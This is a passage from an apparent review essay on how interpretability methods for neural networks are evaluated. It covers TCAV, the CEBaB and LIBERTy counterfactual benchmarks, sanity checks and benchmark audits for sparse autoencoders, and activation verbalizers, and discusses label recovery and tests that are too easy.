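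Mincu and colleagues tested a kind of CAV built from a single time step, and its good results on artificial data didn't carry over to hospital records. On the artificial series, its accuracy in detecting the concept across all time steps was 83 to 93%. On the hospital records, the accuracy of the same kind of CAV was only about 30% for patients with kidney injury, partly because of how the team scored that test. The artificial concept also looks the same from the moment it appears, while kidney injury develops gradually. Mincu and colleagues had warned that the good result might reflect the simplicity of their artificial data.

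*Measuring What Matters* argues more specifically that a finding should transfer when the real task shares the mechanism that produced it. By this reasoning, its Sudoku results should apply to checking whether an official form is complete, because both tasks require many conditions to hold at once. The drop in accuracy after supplying correct concept values also appeared on two real datasets. The paper says the exact numbers probably won't transfer, since real tasks are messier, and cautions against treating a good result as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

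By this reasoning, failures should be more likely than successes to carry over to real data. TCAV's mistake about red requires only that two concepts often occur together, which is common in real data. A success on Elements might not carry over, because real data can add problems such as poor labels and concepts that are hard to recognise.

Nicolson and colleagues met both of those problems when they applied TCAV to a network that detects melanoma. With random images as controls, the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images without the concept as controls raised this to 60 to 75%, but CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The researchers suspect this was because the opposites shared control images. There was no known answer for the melanoma network, so they couldn't say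 which TCAV scores were wrong, but they concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

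## Does the same problem arise in explaining language models?

The same problem arises with language models, but usually in a milder form. Researchers who test explanations of these models rarely define a concept by the outcome label. More often the test is too easy, so a method can pass without finding anything that the model uses. Explanations are easier to check with text than with skin photographs or brain scans, because anyone can rewrite a sentence and see whether the model's output changes.

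### One change to a restaurant review

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 real restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews, changing only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to make it positive, negative or absent. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers judged each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The team then trained several language models to predict the overall rating.

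"Good food" is correlated with the label because people who like the food tend to give more stars. They may also tend to like the service, so comparing the model's average outputs for reviews with and without good food could mix the two effects. In an edited pair, the service is the same in both texts, so only the edit can change the output. A model whose output didn't depend on food would give both texts the same rating, however strongly food and stars are correlated in the data.

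One real pair starts with "The food was average, but the service was terrible." The edited version says "above average". People gave the first text two stars and the second three. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the five ratings (the numbers are invented):

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited review | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
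| True effect of the edit | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effect predicted by an explanation method | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation method has to predict the true effect without seeing the edited review. The team measures the distance between the last two rows in three ways and averages each over many pairs. Cosine distance compares only their directions and is 0.03 here, where 0 means the directions are identical. The size error compares only their lengths, 0.58 and 0.28, and is 0.30. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on both direction and length, and is 0.32. This method gets the direction of the edit's effect on the rating nearly right but underestimates its size by about half.

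Abraham and colleagues included a very simple baseline. It looks for another real review that has the aspects the edited review would have, such as good food and terrible service, and treats it as the edited version. The table shows some of the results for BERT, an older language model, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction (cosine) | Size | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
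| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner (predicts the output from the aspect labels) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP (erases the concept from the activations) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference in average outputs | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The matching baseline was the best at predicting the size of the effect and nearly the best at predicting its direction. TCAV did no better than a random guess on direction. It had a lower L2 error than the baseline on two other models, GPT-2 and an LSTM, but a method can get a low L2 error by predicting almost no effect. On the LSTM, another method had errors of 0.76 for size, 0.76 for L2 and 1.00 for direction, which is what we would expect if it predicted hardly any effect. Its L2 error was still lower than TCAV's (0.78) and the baseline's (0.86).

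TCAV was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, it had no information about whether the edit had made the food better or worse. If a method predicts the same effect for both kinds of edit, its error on one kind offsets its accuracy on the other, so its cosine distance averages 1.00. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the CAVs captured the right concepts.

CEBaB isn't circular, because the answer key comes from the model's response to edits. It is less good at catching label recovery. The table compares the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive:

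| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Someone with only the human ratings of these pairs could rank the four aspects correctly for BERT without running it. The benchmark has no aspect that correlates with the star ratings but that the model ignores, the way the rain network ignored umbrellas.

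Some edited pairs also differ in more than the intended aspect. Crowdworkers wrote two versions of one review, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which was meant to make the ambiance negative, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which was meant to leave it out. Most of the judges agreed that the second text didn't mention ambiance, but people gave the first text one star and the second five. The benchmark counts this difference as an effect of ambiance, although the two texts differ in their overall opinion.

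### Letting a causal model do the editing

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from the variables that influence it, plus random noise. It uses a separate model for each of three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work, identifying a disease from a forum post, and grading a job applicant from a personal statement.

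The equations first generate an applicant's gender, education, work experience and so on. The language model GPT-4o then turns these values into a personal statement, using a randomly chosen persona and a template based on real statements. The team sets GPT-4o to give the same text whenever it gets the same instructions. For the edited version, they change one concept, such as gender, and recompute everything that depends on it, while keeping the noise, persona and template fixed. GPT-4o then writes the statement again.

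LIBERTy addresses several weaknesses of CEBaB, whose reviews are short and cover only four aspects. LIBERTy's texts average 310 to 350 words, each task has at least eight concepts, and some concepts influence others. It also doesn't require a human editor to guess what else should change when one concept changes.

But the answer key measures the effect of changing a concept without holding everything else fixed, which is reasonable but different from measuring whether the model uses that concept. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education described in the new statement, so a model that relies on education and ignores gender could still show an "effect of gender".

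The team tested eight explanation methods on five models. Three of the models had been trained on these tasks, and the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, had not. The team scored each method by the average of CEBaB's three errors and by how often it correctly identified which of two concept changes had the larger effect on a class's probability.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order (higher is better) |
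|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts, as in CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method looks for a similar text that has the changed concept. It measures similarity using the activations of a network that the team trained to predict the label. The label only helps to choose which texts to compare, and the estimated effect comes from the outputs of the model under study, so this isn't label recovery. The method worked best when the model under study was also an encoder trained on the label (error 0.16) and much less well for GPT-4o (0.48). TCAV appeared only as part of a method that uses Shapley values to divide credit among concepts. In the paper's two listed examples, that method found one of the three most important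 concepts.

Toker and colleagues note that edits written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. They argue that people and language models both make the smallest edit they can, so a method scores better on CEBaB if it imitates human editors. This criticism seems too harsh. A small edit is the right one if we want to know whether a model uses a concept, and the model's response to it is a real effect. The two benchmarks give different results at least partly because LIBERTy lets related concepts change too.

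LIBERTy is better than CEBaB at exposing label recovery, because its models differ in how much they respond to the same concept. In the nursing data, the total effect of gender on the outcome was 1.27. The trained model Qwen 2.5 had a sensitivity of 1.31, GPT-4o 0.59 and Llama 3.1 0.23. A score based only on the data would be the same for every model, so it would be about right for Qwen and more than five times too high for Llama. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers trained GPT-4o and Llama to disregard demographic traits. A simpler possibility is that these two models never saw the data, so they could not learn its patterns.

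In the disease data, the equations derive the symptoms from the label, so the symptoms are close to circular concepts. The test still isn't circular, because the team changes a symptom without changing the disease, as if raising creatinine in a healthy patient's record. A bigger worry is that GPT-4o wrote every text and is also one of the models under study.

### Concepts that nobody chose

In all of these tests, someone names a concept and then looks for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round, producing a large set of features that people name afterwards. The idea behind it is that a language model represents many more concepts than a layer has activations, by giving each concept its own direction. The SAE tries to recover those directions by writing the layer's activations $x$ as a sum

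$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is. Almost all the $z_j$ are zero for any given input. The SAE's encoder computes the $z_j$ from the activations, and its decoder stores the directions. Training adjusts both to reconstruct the activations as closely as possible with few active features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good score on the usual tests means an SAE has found the right features.

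They began with artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200 known directions. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

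Differences in how often the features appear partly explain this gap. With the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features. But three of the four designs still showed the gap when all the features were equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

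### Partly random autoencoders

The team then trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, using a layer with 2,304 activations and a dictionary of 73,728 features. They compared them with three kinds of partly random SAE. One kept its directions fixed at random values. Another could adjust its directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting values. The third kept a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The table shows the results for one SAE design:

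| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Nearly random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On a fourth test, interpretability, the best partly random SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test, so no single baseline matched it on all of them. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, across two language models and three layers. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of the tests and not "a verdict against SAEs".

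Sparse probing is the clearest case of a test that is too easy. For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, the researchers pick the single feature that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it, then measure how well that feature classifies other examples. There are 73,728 features, so almost any concept will correlate with some of them by chance. Even a perfect score would show only that the concept can be read from the feature, not that the language model uses it.

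The interpretability test is also too easy, but for a different reason: it doesn't check whether the feature affects the model's output. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that this test doesn't separate the quality of the description from the quality of the feature.

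Causal editing does test whether features affect the output. The researchers change some features of the word "Paris" to their values for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the country but would leave all the other facts alone. The SAE with fully random directions scored 0.55, only slightly better than that.

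The SAE that matched the trained one on this test had "nearly random" directions, but these could change more than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is a large component, given that two unrelated directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the causal editing score fell to 0.68, so the sanity check is more convincing for sparse probing than for causal editing. In the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so the close results there provide very little evidence.

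Earlier work raised a similar doubt by randomising the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to those trained on real language models. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so any structure the features reflect must come largely from the text. As in label recovery, the method describes the data, and the user mistakes this for a description of the model.

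According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers accepted that result on social media but attributed part of it to the automatic scoring of interpretability. If they are right, the result reflects a flaw in the test as much as in SAEs.

### Do better autoencoders get better scores?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, and cites the sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues as complementary. For one part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether the SAEs that recovered the features better also scored higher.

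Spurious Correlation Removal was one of two tests that did badly. It takes a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is a man, removes the SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin included a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. When the test removed 500 features instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64.

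The other test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, comes closest to being truly circular. It picks the features whose removal does the most damage to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and then scores how much more they damage that probe than the probes for other classes. The damage used to select the features is therefore a large part of the score, and the language model's own output plays no role. At the standard setting, the scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. On a real language model, when the tests removed 500 features, scores on both tests fell over the course of SAE training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

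Sparse probing scores did correlate with the SAEs' true quality, at 0.49 to 0.76, when each concept was a single feature that the SAE had room to learn. But when the probe could use 16 features, it was more than 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE, although their true quality varied widely. The test could identify bad SAEs but couldn't distinguish decent ones from good ones.

Scores also vary by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and estimated that two single runs of sparse probing with one feature must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.03 between trained and random directions in the sanity check is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five varied much less, and Chanin considers it the most reliable of the six tests. The artificial data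 couldn't show whether interpretability scores and causal editing are accurate, because both need real text.

### Descriptions in words

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language instead of listing features. A target model processes a text, and a researcher copies its activations into a second model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them. For example, the text might mention the United States, and the question might be what currency the country uses. If the verbalizer outputs "dollar", the answer may have come from the target's activations, or the verbalizer may have inferred that the text was about the United States and supplied the currency from its own training.

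Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two such methods with a model that saw the text and the question but no activations. They used six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used to test verbalizers. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT (trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
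| Patchscopes (needs no such training) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average, although LIT did significantly better on athletes' sports and positions with Llama. The test is too easy, because anyone with the text and some general knowledge can supply the answers. It isn't circular, since the answers don't depend on an outcome label.

In these comparisons, the target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model, so both started with the same stored facts. A verbalizer that read "dollar" from the target would give the same answer as one that produced it from its own stored facts. The test can't distinguish these cases, so the verbalizers may still have read the facts from the target.

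Li and colleagues also checked whether a verbalizer could answer the questions from the text alone. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text with an average accuracy of 64%, the same as LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain LIT's average score, although this doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text.

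A stricter test uses facts that only one of the two models has learned. When Li and colleagues ran it, the verbalizer often made up an answer from its own training instead of reporting information from the target. This control shows whether an answer comes from the target or the verbalizer, just as a correlated but unused concept shows whether a method detects concept use or only recovers the label.

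Training may encourage some verbalizers to rely on the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes verbalizers trained partly on yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", that someone could answer by reading the original text. They also learn to predict the words just before or after the activations they receive, which trains them to recover the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that this text recovery makes the oracles hard to evaluate, and they release a new set of tests, AObench.

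In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model reconstructs a text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model, given only that text, answers questions. A user can then check what the first model recovered. But the second model can still add facts of its own, so a correct answer about the dollar would be no better evidence of what the target model knows.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses a task that avoids much of this problem. The target model has learned a secret word through extra training, and the oracle has to recover the word from the activations. Because the target never writes the word, a success is good evidence that the oracle has read something from inside the model. It doesn't show that the word influences what the model writes.
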